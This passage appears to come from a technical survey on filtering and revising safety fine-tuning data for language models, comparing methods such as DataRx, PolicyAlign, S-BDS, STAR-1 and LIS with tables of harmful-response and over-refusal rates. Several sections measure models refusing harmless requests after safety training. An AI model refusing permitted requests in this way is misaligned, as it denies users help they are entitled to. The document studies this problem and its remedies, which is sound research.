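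Shen and colleagues trained rankers with models of 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters and used them to choose data for a 7-billion-parameter model. When they kept 80% of the data, the two rankers raised the win rate on safety tests by 16 and 19 points over no filtering, while random selection raised it by 5. When they kept only 20%, both rankers raised it by about 14 points and random selection by 15. At that setting, training on less of a contaminated dataset helped as much as choosing the examples with a ranker.

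## Revising flagged examples

Revision keeps a flagged prompt in the training set and changes its answer. It takes more work than exclusion because a person or a model has to write the new answer. A flat refusal is a safe answer, but it can teach a model to decline harmless requests.

### Four kinds of revision

In the example from Fang and colleagues, a novelist asks for a vivid murder scene and Llama 3 agrees to write it. A developer could handle this pair in four ways:

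1. Replace the answer with a refusal, such as "I can't describe a murder in detail."
2. Correct the answer but keep it helpful. The new scene could show a detective finding the body and leave the killing itself off the page.
3. Add safety content to harmless text. This leaves the murder scene alone and changes ordinary answers instead. For example, advice on plotting a crime novel might gain a few phrases about responsible writing and reliable sources.
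4. Have the model restate the answer in its own words. This is called self-distillation, a method that *DataRx* credits to Yang and colleagues (2024). Llama 3 wrote the murder scene in the first place, so its restatement would probably be just as violent. If a person had written the scene, the model might tone it down or refuse.

### What a refusal adds to a hard request

Revising a flagged example keeps the hard request in the training data and replaces the unsafe answer with a refusal, whereas excluding the example removes both. That refusal can be a strong training signal because unlikely tokens produce larger updates. For example, if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05 after a hard request and 0.95 after an easy one, the slope of the loss is 19 times as large for the hard request.

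Fang and colleagues changed both the answers and the mix of requests, but *DataRx* separates the two. The researchers gave each model harmful prompts from Aegis and sorted them into easy ones, which the model refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same refusal, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request." Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral all had lower harmful-response rates after training on the hard examples.

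The refusals were identical, so better answers can't explain the difference. The paper plots the rates but doesn't list them, so the direction of the benefit is clearer than its size. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, hard prompts had an advantage of at most a few points.

### Scoring the missing refusal

*DataRx* also replaces the split into easy and hard with a continuous score. For each answer, it calculates a refusal score *R* by reversing the sign of LARF's score and averaging over all the model's layers. *R* is higher when the activations are closer to those for refusals than to those for harmful answers. A safety example's final score is *R* for the dataset's answer minus *R* for the model's own answer to the same request.

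For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.140 and the model's own answer scored −0.100, so the final score was 0.240. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model's own refusal scored slightly higher than the dataset's, so the final score was −0.024 and the example ranked near the bottom.

For each of seven tasks, the researchers mixed one safety example into every 100 task examples. The table gives the rates of harmful responses, as judged by Llama Guard 3, averaged over the tasks and three test sets. "BT" stands for BeaverTails.

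| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3, BT (%) | Llama 3, Aegis (%) | Qwen2.5, BT (%) | Qwen2.5, Aegis (%) | Mistral, BT (%) | Mistral, Aegis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Random examples | 59.2 | 7.5 | 50.1 | 13.8 | 88.3 | 37.8 |
| Restated by the model (self-distillation) | 21.5 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 20.7 | 82.2 | 39.9 |
| Rewritten in the task's format | 20.5 | 6.1 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 72.6 | 30.1 |
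| Refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 27.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 71.7 | 32.9 |
| Chosen by *DataRx* | 13.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 62.4 | 30.0 |

The comparison with random examples exaggerates the value of the score, because *DataRx* considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, while random sampling can pick any example. Balanced refusals are a fairer comparison. On BeaverTails, they account for about two-thirds of the improvement over random sampling, and the score adds another 9 to 14 points. On Aegis, the score adds only 1 to 3 points, which could be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

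These results also help explain why BeaverTails makes models less safe. When the sample contained only refusals, most of the damage to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 disappeared, which suggests that the dataset's other answers teach models to comply. Choosing the longest answers did similar damage even in Aegis, where it raised Llama 3's rate to 53.7%, probably because long answers in a safety dataset are more likely to engage with the request.

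Another test shows that the model's own answer is useful for ranking examples. The researchers ranked examples by the dataset's answer alone and then by the gap between that answer and the model's. Ranking by the gap gave a lower average rate in all six combinations of model and dataset. With Aegis, Llama 3's rate was 0.7% instead of 3.4%, and with BeaverTails, Mistral's was 40.2% instead of 45.4%.

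The protection varied by task. With the data *DataRx* selected from Aegis, Llama 3's rate was below 1.3% after training on five of the tasks, but 15.0% after training on code and 10.6% after translation.

*DataRx* can also choose from the safety data that GR-SAP generates. Compared with random sampling, it lowered the rate from 12.0% to 3.4% for Llama 3, from 10.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2.5 and from 53.7% to 50.3% for Mistral. The figures for Llama 3 are less certain, because the same table gives rates for Aegis and BeaverTails that differ from the main results by up to 3.5 points.

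### Restating answers in the model's own words

For all three models in *DataRx*, self-distillation made BeaverTails less damaging but Aegis less useful. This is likely because restating an answer brings it closer to the model's own standard of safety, which improves a poor answer but weakens a good refusal. Self-distillation is therefore not a reliable source of refusals that the model doesn't already give.

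When Llama 2 rewrote the safety examples in the format and style of the task data, the harmful-response rate was lower than with random examples in all six cases. A refusal that looks like the task data may be harder for the model to treat as a separate kind of conversation, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Using a written policy to find the gap

A developer may have a safety policy but no safe answers to train on. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy to produce them. A strong language model such as GPT-5.4 first writes requests that would violate the policy. The model being trained then answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without.

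The filter keeps the requests for which the policy changes the answer most. If $y_S$ is the ordinary answer and $y_T$ is the answer written with the policy, the score is

$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_T \mid x) = \log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y_T \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y_S \mid x)}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token when the model doesn't see the policy. Suppose the ordinary answer has a perplexity of 1.5 and the policy-guided answer has a perplexity of 4.5. The score is log 3, or 1.1. If the policy-guided answer had a perplexity of 1.6, the score would be only 0.06, and the filter would probably drop the request.

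The rule favors answers with high perplexity, whereas an upper limit on perplexity would exclude them. A garbled answer could also score high, so the rule depends on the policy-guided answers being sensible.

Wu and colleagues don't fine-tune on the stored answers. The model writes a new answer without the policy, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the prediction of a copy that does have the policy:

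$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, C)\big)$$

Here *C* is the policy and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. In effect, the copy revises the model's answer one token at a time.

The researchers compared the filter with random selection on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same training budget. The harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak was 25.9% with random requests and 12.4% with filtered ones. The rates on Fortress, a set of adversarial requests about national security and public safety, were 28.0% with random requests and 15.8% with filtered ones. The model refused harmless requests from XSTest about equally often in both cases. These reductions in harmful responses are larger than the typical difference between random seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments but smaller than the largest difference, and the researchers tested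 only one model.

Even random selection was far better than no training, since the original model's rates were 62.3% and 61.0%. The main results compare *PolicyAlign* with two simpler uses of the policy:

| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak, harmful (%) | Fortress, harmful (%) | XSTest, harmless requests not fully answered (%) | MATH500, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 53.4 |
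| Policy in the prompt, no training | 33.3 | 43.2 | 14.8 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers from the request generator | 13.7 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 40.4 |
| *PolicyAlign* | 12.4 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 54.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was nearly as safe as *PolicyAlign*, but it lowered maths accuracy by 13 points and caused more over-refusal. Part of the difference may be that the fine-tuned model learned from answers in another model's wording, while *PolicyAlign* trained the model on its own. Training on a model's own wording tends to preserve its existing skills.

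*PolicyAlign* also worked with legal, financial and medical policies. On one financial test, the average harmfulness score fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on a scale of 1 to 5. The model fully answered 99.3% of harmless financial requests, almost the same as before. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fully answered only 85.6%. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell slightly, from 58.9% to 57.3%.

### Correcting medical answers

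The experiments so far revised or selected safety data. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead revised task data in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*. Refusing every flagged question would have left their model with little medicine to learn. They used HealthCareMagic, which contains about 100,000 patients' questions with doctors' answers from an online service. GPT-5.6 Sol scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only 27.7% received a relatively safe score of 1 or 2.

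The same model then revised 45,000 answers. Its instructions were to keep accurate and useful information, correct unsafe claims, avoid firm diagnoses and personal prescriptions, and recommend urgent care where appropriate. It could refuse dangerous requests but had to direct the patient to safe help.

In one example, a student feared getting tetanus from a clogged toilet and described a stiff jaw, shortness of breath and facial spasms. The original answer listed symptoms and gave a vaccination schedule. The revised answer explained that the clogged toilet didn't prove exposure to tetanus, but told the student to seek emergency assessment immediately. The harmfulness score fell from 5 to 1.

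Five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the revised answers in three rounds. If an answer failed, GPT-5.6 Sol revised it again using the clinicians' comments, and if it kept failing, a clinician rewrote it by hand. The other 20,000 revised answers had no clinical review. The researchers mixed these with 5,000 original answers that had scored 4 or 5, then tested whether a selection method could pick good examples from the combined pool.

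Their method, S-BDS, builds on SEAL, the trained ranker from Shen and colleagues. SEAL can concentrate its weights on a few examples, which leaves the rest with weights near zero and no reliable order. On SEAL's original test data, the top 5% of examples received 42% of the total weight. S-BDS adds a penalty for uneven weights:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

where $q_i$ is example *i*'s share of the total weight. With two examples, the sum is −0.69 when the shares are equal and −0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, so minimising it favours equal shares. The penalty reduced the top 5%'s share of the weight from 42% to 13%. The reviewed answers served as the safe dataset that guides the ranker.

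Each selection method kept 20,000 of the 25,000 examples. GPT-4 scored answers to 466 patient questions, and the unsafe rate is the percentage of answers that scored 3 or higher. The health score measures how well answers meet criteria written by physicians, and higher is better.

| Training examples | Llama 3.1, unsafe (%) | Llama 3.1, health score | Qwen3, unsafe (%) | Qwen3, health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
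| All 25,000 | 42.7 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 30.8 |
| Random 20,000 | 37.1 | 14.6 | 18.2 | 31.2 |
| SEAL | 35.3 | 18.9 | 17.4 | 31.3 |
| S-BDS | 30.7 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 31.8 |

The evidence that S-BDS improves on SEAL is weak. With 466 questions, its leads of 4.6 and 3.0 points are about 1.5 and 1.3 standard errors, before allowing for differences between training runs. The researchers used only one random seed. Random selection should have left the share of high-risk answers at about one in five, yet it lowered Llama's unsafe rate by 5.6 points, more than either of S-BDS's leads over SEAL.

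A second experiment says more about revision. The researchers combined the 25,000 reviewed answers with the 20,000 chosen by S-BDS, then varied how often training drew from this set instead of from 50,000 unscreened answers:

| Share of draws from the reviewed and selected set | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, unsafe (%) | 62.0 | 57.3 | 44.4 | 35.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1, health score | 19.9 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
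| Qwen3, unsafe (%) | 30.3 | 28.1 | 21.5 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3, health score | 33.5 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 33.2 | 33.0 |

Llama's unsafe rate fell by 37 points while its health score barely changed. Both models improved steadily as the share of corrected answers rose, which is hard to attribute to chance. The results suggest that corrected task answers can make a model much safer without making it less useful.

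The experiment doesn't show that revision is better than exclusion. The two sets contain different questions, and the researchers didn't train a model on the revised set's questions with their original answers or test a version that dropped the high-risk answers. The tables also omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether training on corrected answers made the models safer than before or only reduced the harm from fine-tuning.

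The revision instructions and the safety test use the same five categories of risk, which probably favours the revised data. The judge seems reasonably reliable, as it agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of 480 sampled answers. Most answers scored 2 rather than 1, so the models usually gave cautious information instead of refusing. The study did not separately test for over-refusal.

### Safety phrases in harmless text

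*Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) leaves harmful task examples in place and revises harmless ones to counteract them. The researchers collected more than 500 phrases, such as "evidence-based" and "reliable sources", from papers on AI and security. GPT-4o writes several versions of an ordinary answer that include some of these phrases. The method discards any version whose helpfulness score drops by more than 10%, keeps the three with the highest perplexity, and repeats the process for up to five rounds.

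The 2024 preprint, Liu, Liang and colleagues' *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, describes a different procedure, in which they add no safety phrases, prompt a language model to answer from another perspective, and keep the versions with the lowest perplexity. Their reason is that they observe safe answers to have low perplexity for a safety-aligned model, and they aim to reinforce that preference. The published paper instead treats high perplexity as a sign of new knowledge.

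Both papers report large benefits. In the preprint, 5% of a training set was harmful, and adding an equal amount of revised text reduced Llama 3's harmful-response rate from 81.5% to 23.5%. The published paper made 10% of the data harmful and revised 5%. Its results for Llama 3, converted here from the percentage of safe responses, are:

| Defence | Openly harmful examples in the data (%) | Obedience examples in the data (%) |
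|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 78.2 |
| Ordinary safety data added | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| Self-distillation | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| Revised text added during fine-tuning | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| Revised text used before, during and after fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| The same three stages without safety phrases | 47.4 | 44.9 |

The safety phrases clearly matter, since removing them raised the rate by about 45 points. The role of perplexity is much less clear, because none of the published tests changes perplexity alone, and the two papers got good results with opposite approaches, one raising it and the other lowering it. A simple check would be to generate one set of versions with safety phrases, then train separate models on those with the highest perplexity, those with the lowest and a random selection.

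When used only during fine-tuning, the revised text worked about as well as ordinary safety data for Llama 3. It did worse for Mistral with openly harmful examples (27.8% against 15.5%, where lower is better) but better for a small Qwen model (25.4% against 38.8%). Its main advantage is that it needs no harmful requests. The near-zero rates required extra training before and after fine-tuning, which a developer could also do with ordinary safety data.

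Self-distillation worked better on openly harmful examples than on obedience examples. A safety-aligned model may refuse to restate instructions for a crime but leave a promise to obey unchanged because the promise looks harmless.

### Refusals, explanations and over-refusal

Refusals usually combine a stock sentence with an explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested which part causes over-refusal. They used a language model to edit safe answers to 256 harmful requests into several forms, then trained base models on each version mixed with 1,024 Alpaca examples.

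For the murder scene, a refusal alone might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." An explanation alone might be "Describing a killing in graphic detail can glorify violence and distress readers." A generic explanation would refer to "this kind of request" without mentioning the killing.

In the table, "harmless" gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that the model did not fully answer. "Harmful" gives the percentage of harmful requests it complied with, first on AdvBench, then on MaliciousInstruct.

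| Form of the safe answers | Llama 3.1, harmless (%) | Llama 3.1, harmful (%) | Mistral, harmless (%) | Mistral, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 61 | 2, 2 | 51 | 1, 0 |
| Refusal alone | 52 | 3, 2 | 44 | 5, 1 |
| Explanation alone | 29 | 2, 6 | 25 | 4, 6 |
| Generic explanation alone | 34 | 3, 2 | 31 | 4, 3 |
| Explanation naming the action | 20 | 4, 5 | 17 | 6, 8 |

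Removing the stock sentence roughly halved over-refusal, and naming the requested action reduced it further, but compliance with harmful requests rose by up to eight points. On four tests that include disguised requests, explanations alone were about as safe as full refusals. The average harmful-response rate for Llama was 20% with explanations alone and 21% with full refusals, and for Mistral it was 15% and 16%.

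Repetition accounts for part of the problem. When Kim and Kim replaced the fixed refusal with 15 different wordings and kept the explanations, the share of harmless requests that Llama left unanswered fell from 61% to 45%. Adding even a friendly stock phrase, "Thank you for asking!", before every explanation raised the share from 29% to 56%.

A model can also learn to link the stock sentence to particular words. In another test, Kim and Kim added the sentence only when a request contained the word "shoot", which affected about 51 of the 256 answers. Llama then fully answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", such as where to shoot a good photo, down from 88%. The rate barely changed for questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal". Questions about money got fewer full answers whichever word the researchers chose, so the effect isn't always limited to the chosen word.

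When developers tell a model to revise flagged answers into refusals, it will often begin with a stock apology, and *DataRx* gives higher scores to short, plain refusals. Training on either kind of refusal could lower the harmful-response rate while increasing over-refusal. One possible remedy is to choose hard requests with *DataRx* and pair them with explanations that name the harmful action. Tests of this remedy should use a chat model that already has safety alignment, because Kim and Kim's base models had no existing refusals to preserve.

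## Which combinations hold up across models, runs and tests

Developers usually combine several filters, but the combined effect isn't the sum of the individual effects. Each filter changes the data that the next one receives, and most shrink the dataset. A combination can therefore seem to make a model safer when the real cause is a change in the amount or mix of data.

### How one filter changes the next

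Which examples a percentage cut removes depends on what else is in the set. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are near-copies of one stock question and have the lowest perplexity. A filter that removes the 5% with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest drops 500 of the copies and the 500 least predictable examples. Removing near-duplicates then reduces the remaining 500 copies to one, leaving 8,501 examples.

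If near-duplicate removal runs first instead, it leaves 9,001 examples, and the perplexity filter then drops 450 from each end. The 450 dropped from the low end are the one remaining copy of the stock question and 449 ordinary examples that happen to be predictable. This order leaves 8,101 examples. If the filter scores responses in safety data, the extra losses could include good refusals. A fixed perplexity limit largely avoids the problem because it applies to each example independently of the others.

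Filters can also change the mix of examples. The next table shows this for a hypothetical pool of 10,000 safety examples, 1,000 of them hard. The perplexity filter keeps 90% of all examples but only 80% of the hard ones. Near-duplicate removal keeps 70% of all examples and 90% of the hard ones, while domain restriction keeps 80% of all examples and 60% of the hard ones.

| Step | All examples left | Hard examples left |
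|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Perplexity filter | 9,000 | 800 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 6,300 | 720 |
| Domain restriction | 5,040 | 432 |
| Exclusion | 4,608 | 0 |
| Revision (instead of exclusion) | 5,040 | 432 |

Fang and colleagues found that unsafe answers typically made up less than 10% of their generated data, so they picked hard examples for half of the safety data where they had enough. A developer who wanted 1,000 safety examples with the same balance would need 500 hard ones, but this pool has only 432 left. In that case, loosening the domain filter might help more than improving the revisions.

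Safety measures can also overlap, so a filter adds less when another measure has already prevented most of the harm. In *Shape it Up!*, exclusion lowered the harmful-response rate far less when the training mixture also contained safety data, although the two mixtures had different shares of harmful examples.

### Keeping the amount of data fixed

Any filter on safety data can lower the mixing ratio, as near-duplicate removal does. Filtering can also shorten training because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a model trained on a smaller dataset goes through fewer training steps when the batch size and number of epochs are fixed.

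The amount of safety data can greatly affect a model's harmful-response rate. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on different amounts of safety data from one source. The rate was 2.75% with 600 examples, 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,800. A filter that cut 1,800 examples to 600 would have to improve the remaining data considerably to match the rate from the full set.

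A fair test can draw the same number of examples from each version of the data, or include a version with the same number removed at random, as the SafeTulu experiments did for a 20% cut. The same control at 40% would help explain why stricter filtering eventually backfired in those experiments. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the language-model judge ran out of safety-degrading examples after removing about 10% of the data, and the gradient filter after about 20%. Without the control, some of that effect could come from training on less data.

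Fully separating the effects of four filters would require 16 versions of the data, one for each combination of filters. With three seeds, that means 48 runs for one model and one task. Fang and colleagues instead added their filters in a fixed order, which requires far fewer runs. However, their experiment doesn't show whether revision would work equally well without the three request filters, which is probably what a developer most needs to know.

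### Variation between runs and tests

The same model can get different safety scores in repeated tests. When Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Given the same request for abuse of Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

Training adds more variation. Fraser and colleagues' widest spread between seeds, nine points across five runs, suggests a standard deviation *s* of about 3.9 points. If two training methods each have *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

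$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 5.5 points for the difference between two single runs, and 2.4 points with five runs each. A difference smaller than about twice the standard error could easily be due to chance, which means about 11 points for single runs and about five points with five runs each.

These limits are only a rough guide because they come from the most variable case in an experiment on small models. Rates near zero usually vary much less, as they did in Fang and colleagues' experiment, but Cao and colleagues found even larger gaps between seeds.

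Fraser and colleagues' Llama models were more harmful on average at a sampling temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found the opposite. It makes sense to test a filter at the temperatures users will choose, and to use the same temperature when comparing models trained on different versions of the data.

Results from open models may not carry over to hosted ones. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly through OpenAI's service, while the open models became more harmful. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model responds.

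Repetition in the test sets adds further uncertainty. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench at several similarity thresholds. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. At 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another request, and at 0.99, more than 11% were almost exact copies. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample.

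A test set with many similar requests measures a model less precisely than the same number of distinct requests would. Suppose AdvBench consisted of 130 groups of four similar requests, and a model always treated the requests in a group alike. At a harmful-response rate of 20%, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points, the same as for 130 separate requests, rather than the 1.8 points expected for 520. Averaging the results within each group first would keep one kind of request from dominating the score. Repetition matters for tests such as those in *GradShield*, which used 100 AdvBench requests.

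### Choosing safety data by quality

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used a filter stack to build a small safety dataset for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. (The name has nothing to do with the STAR score in *Shape it Up!*.) They started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources:

1. **Near-duplicates:** They removed requests that shared runs of five to eight words with others. They then removed requests with a cosine similarity above 0.6, based on weighted word counts, or above 0.7, based on embeddings. This left 40,961.
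2. **New answers:** The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning and an answer for each request, with a relevant safety policy in its prompt.
3. **Quality:** GPT-4o scored each example from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only the 2,368 examples with three perfect scores stayed.
4. **Balance:** They repeatedly removed examples from overrepresented sources and subjects until 1,000 remained.

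The balancing step gives each example a removal score by multiplying its source's share of the data by its subject's share. If the source supplies 30% of the data and the subject makes up 20%, the score is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The score is zero if either share is below average, which protects rare sources and subjects. The first step also removed requests that closely resembled test questions, so that models couldn't do well simply by having trained on them.

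Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these 1,000 examples, without any task data. Harmful-response rates fell from 32–64% to 4–10%, and average reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The safety improvement is far too large to be noise, but it shows the benefit of safety training as a whole, not of filtering.

A comparison at a fixed size is more informative about the quality filter. In this comparison, the medium-scoring examples averaged 7.7. SafeChain is another safety dataset with written reasoning. The harmful-response rates are 100 minus the published safety rates.

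| Safety data | 1.5B model, harmful (%) | 1.5B model, reasoning accuracy (%) | 7B model, harmful (%) | 7B model, reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 44.2 | 54.6 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 32.9 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 29.4 | 59.7 |
| STAR-1, medium-scoring 1,000 | 24.0 | 41.6 | 16.1 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, high-scoring 1,000 | 9.7 | 43.0 | 6.7 | 57.4 |

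The high-scoring examples lowered the rate by an average of 11.9 points more than the medium-scoring ones. This exceeds the rough limit for single runs, which is about eight points when averaged over two models, so the benefit is probably real. It may not come entirely from the scores, though, because Wang and colleagues drew the medium-scoring set from the 40,961 examples and don't describe balancing it in the same way. They didn't test a random selection from that pool, which would probably be a fairer comparison than a deliberately lower-scoring one. They also didn't test the stack without near-duplicate removal or balancing.

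STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. The over-refusal score on XSTest averaged 31% across two models, with each partial refusal counted as half. Adding harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones lowered the score to 22%, but the harmful-response rate rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

The effect of including written reasoning in the data depended on the type of model. Removing it from STAR-1 raised the harmful-response rate by an average of 18.5 points in three reasoning models, but lowered the rate by 0.8 to 6.3 points in three ordinary chat models.

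### Choosing safety data by coverage

Li and colleagues instead selected requests that cover as many kinds of risk as possible. They built their dataset, LIS ("Less is Safer"), using a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable topics, such as biological weapons or copyright law.

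A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often in safety data than in general data. If the two frequencies are $p_s$ and $p_g$, its score is

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} - \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}$$

A feature that is active in 20% of safety prompts and 2% of general prompts has a score of 2.5. Any feature with a positive score counts as a safety feature. The method then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. For example, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a repetitive 212-word request to justify violent protests ranked 18,773rd.

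To test this method, Li and colleagues selected 1,200 examples from one dataset in several ways and trained a Llama 3.1 model on each selection. The harmful-response rate, averaged over six safety tests, was 8.9% with their method and 13.1% with random selection. The largest improvements were on disguised requests.

This 4.2-point gain could be due to chance, since each selection was run only once. Li and colleagues also chose training settings that brought out differences between datasets, which may exaggerate the gain. The selection that minimised coverage averaged 13.2%, almost exactly the same as random selection. They treat this poor result as further evidence that coverage matters, but if coverage were the main cause, minimising it would probably have done noticeably worse than random selection.

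The finished LIS dataset contains 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that look harmful. For the second group, a language model rewrote requests until a guardrail model flagged them but another model judged them harmless. Li and colleagues compared LIS with random selections of the same size, starting from models without safety alignment. The table gives averages over six safety tests and five over-refusal tests:

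| Training data (2,400 examples) | Llama 3.1, harmful (%) | Llama 3.1, over-refusal (%) | Qwen3.5, harmful (%) | Qwen3.5, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| Random, TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| Random, WildJailbreak | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| LIS method, harmful requests only | 2.1 | 56.5 | – | – |
| LIS method, harmless requests only | 27.4 | 18.1 | – | – |

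LIS gave the best balance in both models, mostly because of its mix of harmful and harmless requests. Its harmful requests come from TRIDENT-Edge, and a set of 2,400 chosen by coverage did about as well as a random 2,400 from the same source. The chosen set had a harmful-response rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.3% for the random set, but slightly worse over-refusal. Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless ones roughly halved over-refusal. Training on random harmful requests combined with random harmless ones would show whether LIS needs its selection method.

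In a separate experiment on a chat model that was already safety-aligned, LIS lowered average accuracy on four general tests by 1.2 points. Li and colleagues didn't mix LIS with task data, so their results don't show how well it would preserve safety while a model learns a new task.

### Filtering before fine-tuning begins

Experiments on pre-training data also compare removing harmful text with rewriting it, but they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because the models learn from the filtered text from the start. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then instruction-tuned the models on the same data, which included safety data, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K.

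| Pre-training text | Harmful-response rate after GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| + rewritten text with scores of 1–3 | 33.6 |
| + refusals based on text with scores of 4–5 | 25.1 |
| + educational text about why such content is harmful | 20.0 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that filtering alone makes a model less safe, because the model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful content. The five-point increase is too small to establish this without repeated runs, but the 24-point drop from the filtered version to the final one is probably real. That drop fits the finding that revising fine-tuning examples works better than removing them. Labelling unsafe passages with a special marker during pre-training lowered the rate further, to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during instruction tuning.

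A safety test before GSM8K training would have missed the difference between models with ordinary and safety-focused pre-training, because both had rates near zero at that stage. Their accuracy on standard tests was similar. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but there was none in its test on 300 harmless requests.

Filtering may be more dependable for removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models without documents related to biological threats. Their weaker filter flagged documents using a list of terms, then applied a classifier to part of the data. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8–9% of the total, and they repeated some of the remaining text so that training still totaled 550 billion tokens.

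The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject removed from their training data but about as well on unrelated tests. Later fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, and were far more resistant than models with safeguards added after pre-training. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search the web.

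O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. They also found that filtered models from Maini and colleagues did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A developer who starts with a finished model can filter the fine-tuning data to keep out new harmful knowledge, but this can't remove what the model learned in pre-training.

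### Comparing the combinations

Revising safety data has the best support among the full stacks, since all four of Fang and colleagues' models were safer with revised safety data than after training on task data alone. That difference includes the benefit of adding any safety data, so the table instead compares filtered data with unfiltered data or with data selected another way.

For studies without repeated runs, the last column uses the rough 11-point limit for one model. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed here tried the combination, and a dash means no figure is available.

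| Combination and comparison | Data filtered | Models | Runs per condition | Change in harmful-response rate (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Larger than run-to-run variation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, near-duplicate and domain filters, against raw data (Fang and colleagues) | Safety | Llama 3, OLMo 2 | 3 per task | +0.1, 0.0 | At most 0.2 | No |
| The same filters with exclusion, against raw data | Safety | Llama 3, OLMo 2 | 3 per task | −0.9, 0.0 | At most 0.2 | Probably for Llama 3, no for OLMo 2 |
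| The same filters with revision, against raw data | Safety | Llama 3, OLMo 2 | 3 per task | −5.3, −0.05 | At most 0.2 | Yes for Llama 3, unclear for OLMo 2 |
| STAR-1 with high scores, against medium scores (Wang and colleagues) | Safety | Two reasoning models | No repeats reported | −14.3, −9.4 | +1.4, −0.3 | Probably |
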